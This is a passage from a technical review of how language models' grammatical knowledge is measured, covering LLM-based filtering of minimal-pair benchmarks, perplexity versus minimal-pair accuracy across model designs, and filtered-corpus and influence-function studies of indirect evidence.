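The high agreement in the third row is misleading because about 95% of the labels are sound, so a checker that approved every pair would agree with people about 95% of the time without catching any unsupported labels. Rating the sentences caught more of them but also flagged many sound labels. On a measure that combines both kinds of error, six of the seven checkers did worse than a single human judge on BLiMP, and the best, Gemini's ratings, did only slightly better. The comparison with larger human groups was inconclusive because there were only 19 unsupported labels.

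Test results depend more on which good pairs a checker would remove. Before scoring the ten open-weight models, Tang and Qu chose Gemini's ratings as their main filter and decided what would count as a bias. They then looked only at pairs whose label most human judges supported. The ten models were 18.9 points less accurate on the pairs that Gemini flagged than on the rest (95% confidence interval 15.8 to 22.1). Accuracy was lower on flagged pairs for all 70 combinations of a tested model and a checker. Most of this evidence is French, since Gemini flagged 341 supported pairs in the French collection and only 23 in BLiMP.

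Deleting every pair Gemini flagged raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs did not change it. The following averages for the ten models compare deleting the flagged pairs with removing the labels that speakers reject.

| Collection | All pairs | Without labels that speakers reject | Without pairs that Gemini flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP sample | 78.1% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
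| Quebec French | 81.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% |

Gemini flagged 426 pairs in the French collection, but speakers had rejected only 85 of them. The filter therefore removed hundreds of valid pairs, many of them difficult for the tested models. Gemini also approved 27 of the 112 labels that speakers had rejected.

Any checker might tend to flag difficult pairs, so Tang and Qu repeated the analysis with human judges as the filter. The tested models were 13.7 points less accurate on supported pairs that one judge flagged, and 21.7 points less accurate on those that a majority of three flagged. The difficulty of the pairs evidently explains much of the effect. The gap for Gemini's ratings was 19.5 points, which was clearly larger than for one judge but not larger than for three. When the language models chose between the sentences, the four gaps ranged from 27.5 to 32.2 points. All were larger than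 the gap for three judges, although one of the four differences was uncertain.

The excess suggests that the checkers and the tested models share preferences that people lack, perhaps because they learned from similar text. In one French pair about a painter's materials, 92% of the human judges chose the intended "matériaux" over "médiums". All seven checkers flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred the intended sentence. The two sentences differ in a noun, not in structure, so some of the bias may lie in vocabulary. Tang and Qu did not separate the possible causes.

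They then froze the whole procedure and repeated it on 756 Dutch pairs. People had rated these sentences individually on a seven-point scale, so a label counted as supported if the intended sentence tended to get higher ratings. The tested models were 13.4 points less accurate on the supported pairs that Gemini flagged, and removing all flagged pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random removal. But only one of the seven checkers had a gap clearly larger than that of a single human rater, and filtering by Gemini or by people led to almost the same average accuracy. The Dutch results therefore confirm that automatic filtering makes a test easier, but not that it is always worse than human filtering.

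Filtering the test items did not change the ranking of the ten models much. At most two of the 45 pairwise comparisons reversed between the unfiltered, human-filtered and Gemini-filtered tests.

### What a sound test set needs

Checking the labels takes several human judges per pair. In *TatBLiMP* (2026), a set of Tatar pairs, a native speaker checked every pair and discarded those in which the sentence labeled wrong was acceptable. This is more thorough than checking a sample, but in Tang and Qu's data one judge caught only about half of the unsupported BLiMP labels, and most of the pairs that judge flagged were sound. Adding judges mainly reduced these false alarms. Popa and colleagues used large groups of judges and also removed 13 of their handwritten Romanian items for flaws such as a second agreement error in one of the sentences.

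It also helps to check whether each pair isolates the intended rule, because a choice between the two sentences can't show this. Linguistics students checked 50 pairs from each paradigm in *RuBLiMP* for this and judged 94.35% of them to be sound.

A language model can still help find suspicious pairs, as long as people make the final decision. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them, and publishing each judge's answers. For *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) discarded pairs that Llama 3.1 405B couldn't solve, to make sure the task was feasible. This filter may also have made the test easier for other language models.

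Their design handles word frequency well. It starts with two correct sentences, "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyze", and swaps the nouns to make two incorrect ones. A preference for the more frequent noun helps a model on one comparison and hurts it on the other. A test also needs varied sentence structures, which BLiMP often lacks, according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023).

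| Problem | Effect on scores | Effect on the order of models |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words | A few points overall, and more than 20 in some paradigms | Can be large when models are close |
| Unsupported labels | About two points too low | Small |
| Filtering by a language model | Too high, by 1.6 to 5.6 points compared with random removal | Small |

Word choice is the only one of these problems that clearly affects rankings. Algayres and colleagues compared small models trained on 100 million words. On a test of word meaning, the gap between the best and worst models was 3.8 times as large for the rarest words as for the most frequent ones, but on agreement it was only 1.26 times as large.

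Even a new sample of common words can change the ranking of larger models. Among the seven base models in *FreqBLiMP*, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 came last on the original BLiMP, first on the pairs White and Arase regenerated with frequent words, and fourth on those with the rarest words. Llama 3.1 70B fell from second on the original to sixth on the frequent-word pairs. The seven models were within four points of one another on every version, so a lead of a point or two on one set of words is weak evidence that a model knows more grammar.

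## Comparing perplexity with minimal-pair accuracy across models

A model could fail a whole class of grammatical tests with almost no effect on its perplexity. To see how far the two measures diverge in practice, researchers rank several models by each measure and compare the rankings. The rankings usually agree when the models differ widely in quality, and agree less when their perplexities are close. The clearest disagreements involve models trained on parse trees, which mark the phrases in each sentence, as well as on plain text.

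### Comparisons in which the measures agree

While tuning their LSTMs, Gulordava and colleagues trained 68 versions for each of their four languages, varying settings such as layer size and learning rate. In every language, versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate on agreement. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. Squaring these correlations shows that perplexity accounted for about 30% of the variation in accuracy in Hebrew and 61% in English.

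They also compared a 5-gram model, the full LSTM, and an LSTM that could use only a five-token window. Each cell below gives perplexity, then accuracy on nonce sentences.

| Model | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 147.8 / 52.8% | 168.9 / 43.4% | 122.0 / 61.7% | 166.6 / 56.8% |
| LSTM with a five-token window | 62.6 / 78.0% | 71.6 / 58.2% | 59.9 / 77.5% | 61.1 / 85.7% |
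| Full LSTM | 45.2 / 85.5% | 52.1 / 74.1% | 42.5 / 80.8% | 48.9 / 88.8% |

Both measures rank the three models the same way in all four languages, but similar drops in perplexity can come with different gains in accuracy. Removing the five-token limit lowered perplexity by a little under 20 points in both English and Hebrew, while accuracy rose by 16 points in English and only 3 in Hebrew.

Marvin and Linzen's three models had perplexities of 157.5 (the 5-gram model), 78.65 (the LSTM) and 61.10 (the LSTM with grammatical labels), and overall accuracy rose as perplexity fell. Marvin and Linzen had hoped to separate the two measures and called this outcome "unsatisfying". They also expected it, because each model had richer information than the one before. Three models are weak evidence, since two unrelated rankings of three items match one time in six.

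The order also holds strictly in only nine of the 15 constructions tested. Two models tie in three of the others, and the order is different in the remaining three. For example, the plain LSTM scored 99% on sentences such as "The bankers knew the officer smiles", while the LSTM with labels scored 93% despite its better perplexity.

### Two early disagreements

*The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure* (Tran, Bisazza and Monz, 2018) compared a transformer with an LSTM on the Wikipedia agreement sentences from 2016. In the paper's first version, the transformer had lower perplexity (71.39 against 75.17), but the LSTM was more accurate on agreement. The LSTM's advantage grew with the number of attractors and the distance between subject and verb. Marvin and Linzen cited the result as a reason to supplement perplexity. They reported that the transformer made three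 times as many errors as the LSTM on difficult agreement sentences.

In a revised version of the paper, the disagreement between the two measures disappeared. Tran and colleagues searched more widely for good training settings, and the LSTM then had the better perplexity too, 67.06 against 69.14. The original disagreement depended on a perplexity gap of about 5%, small enough for a change of settings to reverse.

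Kuncoro and colleagues found another kind of disagreement using the same Wikipedia sentences. They compared an ordinary LSTM with a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), a model that builds a parse tree as it predicts the words. Whenever an RNNG completes a phrase, it replaces the phrase with a single vector. "The flowers in the vase" becomes one vector, which ideally represents mainly "flowers", so "vase" no longer stands between the subject and the verb. They also trained a third model, an LSTM, on the same trees written as flat sequences of brackets and words.

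The ordinary LSTM had the lowest perplexity, at 72.6, compared with 77.9 for the RNNG and 79.2 for the LSTM trained on flat trees. But the RNNG made about 30% fewer errors than the ordinary LSTM on sentences with four or five attractors. The LSTM trained on flat trees did no better than the ordinary one on sentences with several attractors, so training on trees was not enough to improve accuracy. Kuncoro and colleagues attributed the RNNG's advantage to the step that merges each phrase into one vector.

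Two details weaken the contrast. An RNNG assigns a probability to a sentence together with one tree, so the probability of the sentence alone is a sum over all possible trees, which are too many to list. Kuncoro and colleagues estimated this sum from 100 sampled trees per sentence, a method that tends to overstate perplexity, so the true gap may be smaller than five points. The RNNG was also slightly less accurate than the LSTM on sentences with no attractor or one, which made up 99% of the test. Over the whole test, the LSTM therefore almost certainly had both lower perplexity and higher accuracy, and the RNNG was more accurate only on the rare, hard sentences with two or more attractors.

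Kuncoro and colleagues also trained RNNGs that built their trees in three different orders. Their perplexities, this time for sentence and tree together, were 94.9, 95.9 and 96.5, and their error rates with four attractors were 8.9%, 9.9% and 9.7%. The model with the lowest perplexity also made the fewest errors. But it would be hard to predict from the 1% difference in perplexity between the first two models that the second would make about a tenth more errors.

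### Thirty-four test suites and twenty models

The main study of the question is by Hu and colleagues, who crossed five types of model with four amounts of training text and tested all 20 combinations on their 34 suites. Each suite usually has 20 to 30 items. Together, the suites cover 16 of the 47 phenomena that a standard introductory syntax textbook reviews. Hu and colleagues sorted them into six groups:

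| Group | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Match a verb to its subject in number |
| Licensing | Accept reflexives and polarity items only where an earlier word permits them |
| Garden-path effects | Recover from a misleading first reading of a sentence |
| Gross syntactic expectation | Expect a second clause after an opening such as "although" |
| Centre embedding | Match subjects to verbs when one clause sits inside another |
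| Long-distance dependencies | Connect a word such as "what" to a distant position in the sentence |

Most suites use a two-by-two design, which compares surprisal in four versions of a sentence. One garden-path item begins "The child kicked in the chaos found". Readers first take "kicked" as the main verb and are surprised by "found", which shows that the child was the one being kicked. "Forgotten" can't be the main verb here, so it prevents the misreading, and so does adding "who was". The surprisals in this example are invented:

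| Version | Beginning of the sentence | Surprisal of "found" in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | The child kicked in the chaos found | 15 |
| B | The child forgotten in the chaos found | 11 |
| C | The child who was kicked in the chaos found | 8 |
| D | The child who was forgotten in the chaos found | 7 |

The model passes the item only if "found" is less surprising in both B and C than in A, and the difference between C and D is smaller than the difference between A and B. Here C and D differ by 1 bit, and A and B differ by 4 bits, so the model passes.

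The third condition keeps a model from passing for the wrong reason. If surprisal fell from A to B only because "found" occurs more often near "forgotten" than near "kicked" in the training text, it would fall by about the same amount from C to D, and the model would fail.

All four of these sentences are grammatical, so garden-path suites test whether a model follows sentence structure, not whether it detects a violation. Other suites use violations. One that Hu and colleagues wrote themselves contrasts "What he did after coming in from the rain was eat a hot meal" with an ungrammatical version in which "devoured" replaces "did". It also includes the reverse case, where the sentence ends in "was a hot meal", so "devoured" is correct and "did" is not. Accuracy on a suite is the share of items that meet all its conditions, so chance accuracy is about 25%.

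The five types of model were a 5-gram model, an ordinary LSTM, an "ordered-neurons" LSTM with a built-in preference for nested structure, an RNNG, and a transformer with the design of GPT-2. Hu and colleagues trained each on news text of four sizes and measured perplexity on the same held-out news text:

| Model | 1 million tokens | 5 million | 14 million | 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 240.2 | 158.6 | 125.6 | 106.1 |
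| LSTM | 98.2 | 65.5 | 59.1 | 57.1 |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 71.8 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| RNNG | 122.5 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 design | 529.9 | 183.1 | 37.0 | 32.1 |

Training the 5-gram model on more text cut its perplexity by more than half, but its accuracy on the test suites never rose noticeably above chance. The model learned more word sequences, which help it predict text but don't help on tests designed to require more than familiar sequences.

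Among the neural models trained on the same amount of text, perplexity predicted accuracy poorly. The RNNG had a higher perplexity than the ordinary LSTM at every size, but its average accuracy was clearly higher. Accuracy also varied widely among models trained on the full 42 million tokens, and perplexity did not explain the differences.

The type of model also mattered more than the amount of text. An RNNG matched the accuracy of a model that used no parse trees but had trained on about 100 times as many tokens. Versions of GPT-2 trained on 14 and 42 million tokens scored about as well as OpenAI's original, which had trained on more than 100 times as much text.

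### Which of the perplexities are comparable

Not all the perplexities in the table are comparable. For every design except GPT-2, Hu and colleagues replaced words that appeared fewer than twice in the training text with a general label. This left 24,000 distinct words in the smallest corpus and 170,000 in the largest. A model trained on more text therefore had more words to choose among, which can raise its perplexity even if it has learned more. This may be why the ordered-neurons LSTM's perplexity rose slightly between 5 and 14 million tokens. A fall in perplexity along a row is still a real improvement.

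The GPT-2 models have a different problem. They used the token vocabulary of OpenAI's original GPT-2, which was built from much more text, so even the model trained on 1 million tokens started with some information about which strings of letters form useful units. Hu and colleagues put these perplexities on a common scale by dividing the log-probability by the number of words instead of tokens. For example, a text of 100 words and 130 tokens with a log-probability of −300 has a perplexity of about 10 per token and 20 per word.

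In a preliminary check, Hu and colleagues also trained the GPT-2 design on whole words, keeping the same training text and changing only how it was divided into tokens. Perplexity remained good, but accuracy on the suites dropped sharply. This is one of the few cases not involving parse trees in which the two measures seem to disagree.

The two LSTMs and the RNNG in each column shared a vocabulary, so mismatched vocabularies can't explain the RNNG's higher accuracy. But the models differed in size. Those trained on 1 million tokens ranged from 13 million parameters in the LSTM to 124 million in the GPT-2 design. Like Kuncoro and colleagues, Hu and colleagues could only approximate the RNNG's word probabilities.

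### Transformers trained on parse trees

*Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (Qian, Naseem and colleagues, 2021) removed most of these differences. All its models had the size and design of the smallest GPT-2 and used its tokens. One group was trained on plain news text. A second group was trained on the same text with brackets marking the phrases, and predicted both the brackets and the words. A third group was like the second, except that one part of the network used only the current phrase and another part used only the material outside it.

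The researchers trained at least three copies of each model from different random starting points. These are the average accuracies after training on the larger of two news corpora, with the original GPT-2 for comparison:

| Model | Suites of Hu and colleagues | Sample of BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 66.5% | 70.8% |
| With brackets | 72.3% | 75.1% |
| With brackets and restricted attention | 74.8% | 75.3% |
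| Original GPT-2 | 80.8% | 82.7% |

The first three models had very similar perplexities but differed by up to 8 points on the suites and 4.5 on BLiMP. More training text improved both perplexity and accuracy for all of them. So perplexity reflected the benefit of more text but not of the brackets.

Yoshida and Oseki (2022), in *Composition, Attention, or Both?*, similarly compared seven models that all had about 16.6 million parameters, trained on the same 42 million tokens of text and split words into tokens the same way. They also built a model that combines a transformer's attention with the RNNG's step of merging each finished phrase into one vector.

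| Model | Trained on parse trees | Merges phrases | Accuracy on the suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No | No | 48.1% |
| LSTM | No | No | 56.6% |
| Transformer with brackets and restricted attention | Yes | No | 69.6% |
| LSTM with brackets | Yes | No | 72.5% |
| Transformer with brackets | Yes | No | 75.4% |
| RNNG | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |
| New model | Yes | Yes | 83.8% |

Training on parse trees generally improved both perplexity and accuracy. But among the models trained on trees, the two transformers with brackets had better perplexity and lower accuracy than the RNNG and the new model. The new model also scored higher than the original GPT-2, which is about seven times as large and was trained on about 250 times as much text.

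Both studies calculated the perplexity of the tree-trained models by giving them a parse tree of each test sentence. The parser that produced these trees had read the whole sentence, so a tree can reveal information about later words. Comparisons with models that received only text are therefore approximate. The comparison between the RNNG and the transformers with brackets is fairer because they all received the same trees.

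### Why the rankings differ

Differences in vocabulary explain some of the irregularities in Hu and colleagues' table, but not the main result, because both Qian and colleagues, and Yoshida and Oseki, found similar disagreements between perplexity and accuracy among models that shared a vocabulary.

The range of models explains more. A correlation shrinks when we look only at models of similar quality, even if the underlying relation stays the same. If r is the correlation over the full range, and u is the spread of perplexity in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full group, the expected correlation in the narrower group is:

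r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

The formula assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter throughout. It reduces the English correlation of −0.78 to −0.38 for a group of models with one third of the original spread. Gulordava and colleagues compared models with many different settings, probably including some poor ones. Qian and colleagues compared models with nearly equal perplexity, so perplexity could predict little of the variation in accuracy. Some of the apparent conflict between studies comes from this difference in the range of perplexity.

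Range can't explain a reversed ranking, in which a model such as the RNNG has higher perplexity but also higher accuracy. These reversals come mostly from models trained on parse trees. The trees provide information about phrase structure that the wording alone doesn't, and most of the tests measure phrase structure. The trees help less in predicting the many words that depend on topic or set phrases. Among models trained only on text, such as those compared by Gulordava and colleagues, lower perplexity usually accompanies higher accuracy, so the evidence for a strong disagreement between the two measures is weaker for ordinary language models.

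The choice of test sentences also matters. Kuncoro and colleagues trained LSTMs with different numbers of hidden units, which determine how much a network can store about the preceding words. The last three columns show the error rate for each network size.

| Attractors | Share of test sentences | 50 units | 150 units | 350 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| One | 4.3% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
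| Two | 0.77% | 15.7% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Three | 0.17% | 26.1% | 14.3% | 9.7% |
| Four | 0.05% | 34.7% | 17.6% | 13.8% |

On sentences without attractors, all three models were close to perfect, so even a large improvement could raise accuracy by only a point or two (a ceiling effect). With four attractors, the same models were 21 points apart. In their presentation, Kuncoro and colleagues put the difference in perplexity between 50 and 150 units at about 10%, while the error rate with four attractors fell by half. Both measures favored the larger network, but the improvement was much larger in error rate than in perplexity.

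Hard sentences can also be flawed tests. In about 80% of the sentences with several attractors, the subject was the first noun, so a model could pass by matching the verb to that noun without using the sentence's structure.

An average over many rules can hide where a disagreement comes from. Yoshida and Oseki broke down their results by group of suites. On licensing, the RNNG scored 83.0% and the new model 87.0%, while the transformer with brackets scored 61.1%. On agreement, the transformer with brackets was slightly ahead at 81.3%, compared with 77.8% for the RNNG and 79.5% for the new model. Licensing makes up almost a third of the suites, so it accounts for most of the overall gap. A collection with more agreement suites and fewer licensing suites could have ranked the models in the same order as perplexity.

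### Small transformers from 2026

*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) provides newer evidence from models trained only on text. Kunz trained 125-million-parameter transformers on English text machine-translated from 24 languages and, for comparison, on text originally written in English. All the models used the same tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Kunz measured their perplexity on web text originally written in English and their accuracy on BLiMP.

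With 100 megabytes of training text per model, the published scores give a correlation of only −0.37 between perplexity and BLiMP accuracy. These four models show how loose the relation was:

| Source of the training text | Perplexity | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Originally English | 29.1 | 67.1% |
| Translated from Hebrew | 46.8 | 65.1% |
| Translated from Tamil | 46.8 | 67.5% |
| Translated from Northern Sami | 65.1 | 67.3% |

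The Northern Sami model had more than twice the perplexity of the English one and the same accuracy. The Hebrew and Tamil models had equal perplexity but differed by more than two percentage points in accuracy. Part of the scatter may be chance variation in training, since all 25 models had accuracies between 63% and 68%.

Kunz also trained models on up to 1 gigabyte of text. Their scores show the effect of range clearly:

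| Models included | Perplexity | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 15.3 to 73.3 | −0.90 |
| Without Upper Sorbian and Northern Sami | 15.3 to 34.9 | −0.55 |
| Only translations with more than 1 gigabyte of source text | 21.0 to 26.0 | −0.29 |

Upper Sorbian and Northern Sami had by far the least source text, and their models did poorly on both measures. The strong correlation in the first row comes mostly from these two models. Among the 18 models in the last row, which differ little in perplexity, the correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance.

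The two measures also depended on different properties of the training text. With 100 megabytes, models had lower perplexity if the translated text used a more varied vocabulary or if the translation software was better at the source language. Neither property predicted BLiMP accuracy well. With 1 gigabyte, accuracy was higher for translations from languages whose syntax resembles that of English, but perplexity was not consistently lower. Depending on its training text, a model can evidently learn a language's vocabulary better than its grammar, or the reverse.

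For small transformers, perplexity separates good models from bad ones but doesn't reliably rank similar ones. This disagreement with minimal-pair accuracy is milder than the reversals among models trained on parse trees. It is uncertain how far the result extends to the largest current models, which are thousands of times bigger than Kunz's.

Large models are hard to compare on perplexity because each family usually has its own tokeniser, so published per-token figures are not comparable across families. Accuracy can also distinguish models poorly. Llama-3 70B scored only about a point higher on BLiMP than GPT-2. Larger models don't always do better on harder material. On the polarity pairs of Güven and colleagues, Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters did no better on average than small single-language models trained on 100 megabytes of text. However, the large models had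 to cover many languages, so this comparison doesn't cleanly test whether perplexity predicts accuracy.

### Choosing a measure

Perplexity is better for checking whether a change to a model or its training improves overall prediction. It needs no specially written sentences and uses every word of the test text, so it can detect small improvements. Hu and colleagues divided the total log-probability by the number of words, which makes the comparison fairer when models have different tokenisers.

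Minimal pairs are better than perplexity for testing whether a model has learned a particular rule. They also suit comparisons between models with different tokenisers, because the score depends only on which sentence in each pair a model gives the higher probability, so the models don't need to predict the same units of text. Splitting a word into more tokens can still affect the result for individual pairs.

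A researcher who claims that a new design improves grammar needs to measure both perplexity and accuracy. If both improve, the new model may just be better at prediction in general. If accuracy improves while perplexity stays the same, as with Qian and colleagues' brackets, a specific effect on grammar is more likely. The researcher should also report accuracy separately for each rule and level of difficulty, because the RNNG's advantage over the LSTM in Wikipedia sentences appears only when the rare sentences with several attractors are scored separately.

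## Changing the training data and following models as they learn

A model that prefers "The keys to the cabinet are here" to "The keys to the cabinet is here" may have learned the agreement rule, or its training text may have contained "the keys to the cabinet are" or something close to it. Testing with nonce sentences and rare words makes the second explanation less likely, but the training text can still contain many sentences with the same structure. A researcher who controls the training text can remove those sentences, train a new model on the rest and run the same test.

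*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) gives an extreme example of memorisation inflating a score. It re-examines a network that learned artificial languages from small samples of letter strings. For one language, nearly 96% of the million test samples were the strings "a" and "aa", which were both in the training set. For another, only six of the 13,717 different test strings were among the ten training samples. The network had seemed to learn some complex languages better than simple ones, probably because those complex languages allow fewer strings, so memorising the training set was enough for a good score.

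In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) study language models using two terms from research on how children learn language. Direct evidence for a construction means sentences that contain it. Indirect evidence means other sentences from which a learner can infer what is grammatical. If a model still passes a test after researchers remove all the direct evidence from its training data, it must have used indirect evidence.

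### Removing a construction from the training text

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (2024). They chose 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP and wrote a filter for each that deleted every matching sentence from the English Wikipedia text Gulordava and colleagues had used. For each phenomenon, they trained LSTMs and transformers from scratch on the remaining text, tested them on the corresponding BLiMP pairs, and compared them with models trained on the unfiltered text.

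One pair contrasts "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" with the ungrammatical version ending in "itself". The filter for this pair deletes every training sentence in which the subject of a reflexive's verb contains a relative clause. It keeps sentences like "The patients saw themselves" and "The patients who called are waiting". The training text still contains many reflexives and many relative clauses, but never in this combination, so the model can't pass by recalling a sentence of the same form.

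For passives, determiner–noun agreement and plural subjects, the filters delete the construction only where it occurs with words that BLiMP uses. Those experiments therefore test only whether a model extends a rule it has seen to words it hasn't seen in that construction.

Removing the direct evidence generally lowered accuracy only modestly. Transformers had better perplexity than LSTMs trained on the same text, but they generalised no better to the missing constructions. Among models trained only on plain text, the cross-model comparisons had produced few such direct disagreements between perplexity and grammatical accuracy.

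Whether transformers and LSTMs perform equally well may depend on how much text they are trained on. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tests models on rules for which children supposedly hear too little direct evidence. Transformers improved faster than LSTMs as the training text grew, and LSTMs needed a larger Wikipedia sample before they generalised across all the rules tested. The 5-gram models failed even with the largest corpus.

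Indirect evidence also has limits. English speakers accept "Who do you wanna invite?" but generally reject "Who do you wanna leave first?" as a question about which guest should go. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, models trained on Wikipedia did particularly badly on this contrast, and GPT-2 scored below chance. Only 0.011% of the sentences in the largest Wikipedia corpus contain "wanna", so these models had few examples to learn from. Models trained on text closer to what children hear did better on "wanna", question formation and binding.

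Researchers can also add examples to the training data instead of removing them, as Renduchintala and Bhatia did with difficult constructions for a small GPT-2. Adding examples shows that direct evidence helps, although models can often handle a construction without it, as removal experiments show.

### Finding the sentences a model relies on

Filtered training shows that indirect evidence exists, but not which sentences provide it. A researcher could remove suspected sentences and retrain, but that tests only one guess at a time. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched the whole corpus without first guessing which sentences mattered. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a particular behaviour of the finished model.

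They worked with the same 15 phenomena and the same Wikipedia text, about 2.4 million sentences after sampling. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Train five transformers with 67 million parameters each on the full text, differing only in their random starting weights.
2. For each phenomenon, measure how strongly each model prefers the grammatical sentences in several hundred BLiMP pairs.
3. Give every training sentence a score for how much it supports that preference.
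4. Discard the direct evidence, using the filters of Patil and colleagues, and keep the 60,000 remaining sentences with the highest scores, about 2.5% of the corpus.
5. Retrain the models without those sentences and test them on BLiMP pairs that played no part in the scoring.

Minimal-pair accuracy is unsuitable for step 2 because it changes only when a pair flips from wrong to right. Dai and colleagues replaced it with a quantity that responds to small changes:

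pair loss = ln(1 + P(ungrammatical) / P(grammatical))

If the grammatical sentence is three times as probable, the loss is ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If it is 99 times as probable, the loss is about 0.01. Pairs that the model gets wrong or is nearly undecided about therefore contribute the most to the loss.

The score in step 3 is:

influence = qᵀBg / √(gᵀBg)

Here g is the gradient of the training sentence's loss, a list of how that loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. The vector q is the corresponding gradient for the average pair loss. The matrix B adjusts for the training loss being more sensitive to some combinations of weights than to others. The score is high if adjusting the weights to make the training sentence more probable would also strengthen the preference for grammatical sentences. The divisor keeps sentences with unusually large gradients from dominating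 the ranking.

These scores are approximations, so the retraining in step 5 gives stronger evidence. For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues also trained a control model on data with 60,000 random sentences removed, matched to the indirect evidence in length and roughly in word frequency. Every retrained model started with the same weights as its original and was trained on the remaining sentences in the same order. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences for all 15 phenomena and all five starting points. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

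The damage was also specific to the phenomenon whose evidence was removed. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3. The selected sentences therefore help with their own phenomenon in particular, beyond any general value as training material.

Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result, since removing the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test pairs did less harm. For the five phenomena with at least 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, removing that many also did less harm. But this second comparison doesn't show that indirect evidence is more useful, because the researchers picked the direct evidence at random and the indirect evidence for its influence.

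These are three of the influential sentences, with the wrong word of each test pair in brackets:

| Test pair | Influential training sentence | What it shares with the construction | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves [itself]. | Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves. | A reflexive whose verb has a subject | A relative clause inside the subject |
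| Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed her [herself]. | Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him. | A clause beginning with "that" | A pronoun as the object of that clause's main verb |
| Raymond is selling this sketch [sketches]. | It is not positioned to compete with those products. | "This", "those" or a similar word before a noun | A noun from BLiMP's word list |

Each sentence contains part of the construction. To see whether this holds generally, Dai and colleagues counted how many of a filter's structural conditions each sentence met. In the 11 phenomena where they could compare, the indirect evidence met these conditions 1.3 to 62 times as often as the random sentences did, with a median of 4.7. Related phenomena also shared more evidence. Two phenomena from the same BLiMP group had 11.7% of their sentences in common on average, compared with 5.8% for two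 from different groups.

The largest drops should be interpreted more cautiously because they mostly occurred where the original models had hardly learned the contrast, such as a type of question on which they scored 31%. A model that fails most pairs can't lose much knowledge of the rule, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that removing sentences may just have shifted its preferences among BLiMP's sentence patterns. The held-out pairs come from the same templates as the pairs used for scoring, so results on them can't rule this out. The filters may also have missed some direct evidence, and nobody checked a sample by hand.

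On BLiMP's polarity items with "only", the original models scored a respectable 82%, but removing the indirect evidence from the training data lowered accuracy by 42 points more than removing random sentences did. Two models with the same score on a paradigm could differ a great deal in how much training text supports that score.

### When two rules fit the same text

Suppose a model reads only sentences like "The keys to the cabinets are here", where the subject and the noun nearest the verb are both plural. These sentences fit both a hierarchical rule, where the verb agrees with its subject based on how the phrases nest, and a linear rule, where it agrees with the nearest noun. After "The keys to the cabinet", the hierarchical rule predicts "are" and the linear rule predicts "is". Researchers can keep such sentences out of the training text and then test the model on them to find out which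 rule it adopted.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained small transformers on an artificial English of about 70 words. In one task, the models turned statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the training questions fitted both rules. The training data also included statements to be copied unchanged, and only these statements varied between experiments.

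The statements that the models copied during training affected which rule they learned for questions. When none of the statements had a relative clause inside the subject, all 50 training runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all of them had one, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Such a clause separates the subject from its verb by a variable distance, so nearby words no longer help much in predicting the verb.

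Training loss was consistent across runs, and every model reached 100% on new questions of the ambiguous kind. With a mixture of statements, however, some runs ended at 100% on the questions that separate the rules and others at 0%, although they differed only in their random seeds. Loss, and therefore perplexity, on text like the training text could not have distinguished these models.

In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether evidence for the hierarchical rule in one language leads a model to prefer that rule in another. They first trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 50 million tokens of English, German, Russian or Japanese. They used two versions of this text, one with many sentences that favour the hierarchical rule, such as those with a noun phrase between subject and verb, and one without any. They then froze the network's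 main layers and continued training on English text that also had no such sentences, so that mostly the vectors representing words could still change. If the first version led to better English agreement, the preference for the hierarchical rule must have carried over.

The main test was CLAMS, a set of template sentences that Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues published in 2020. The study also used the English part of MultiBLiMP.

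| First language | CLAMS, no evidence in first language | CLAMS, with evidence | Gain on CLAMS with separate vocabularies | Gain on MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | 0.8 points | 8.5 points |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | 0.8 points | −2.5 points |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | −0.3 points | 2.0 points |

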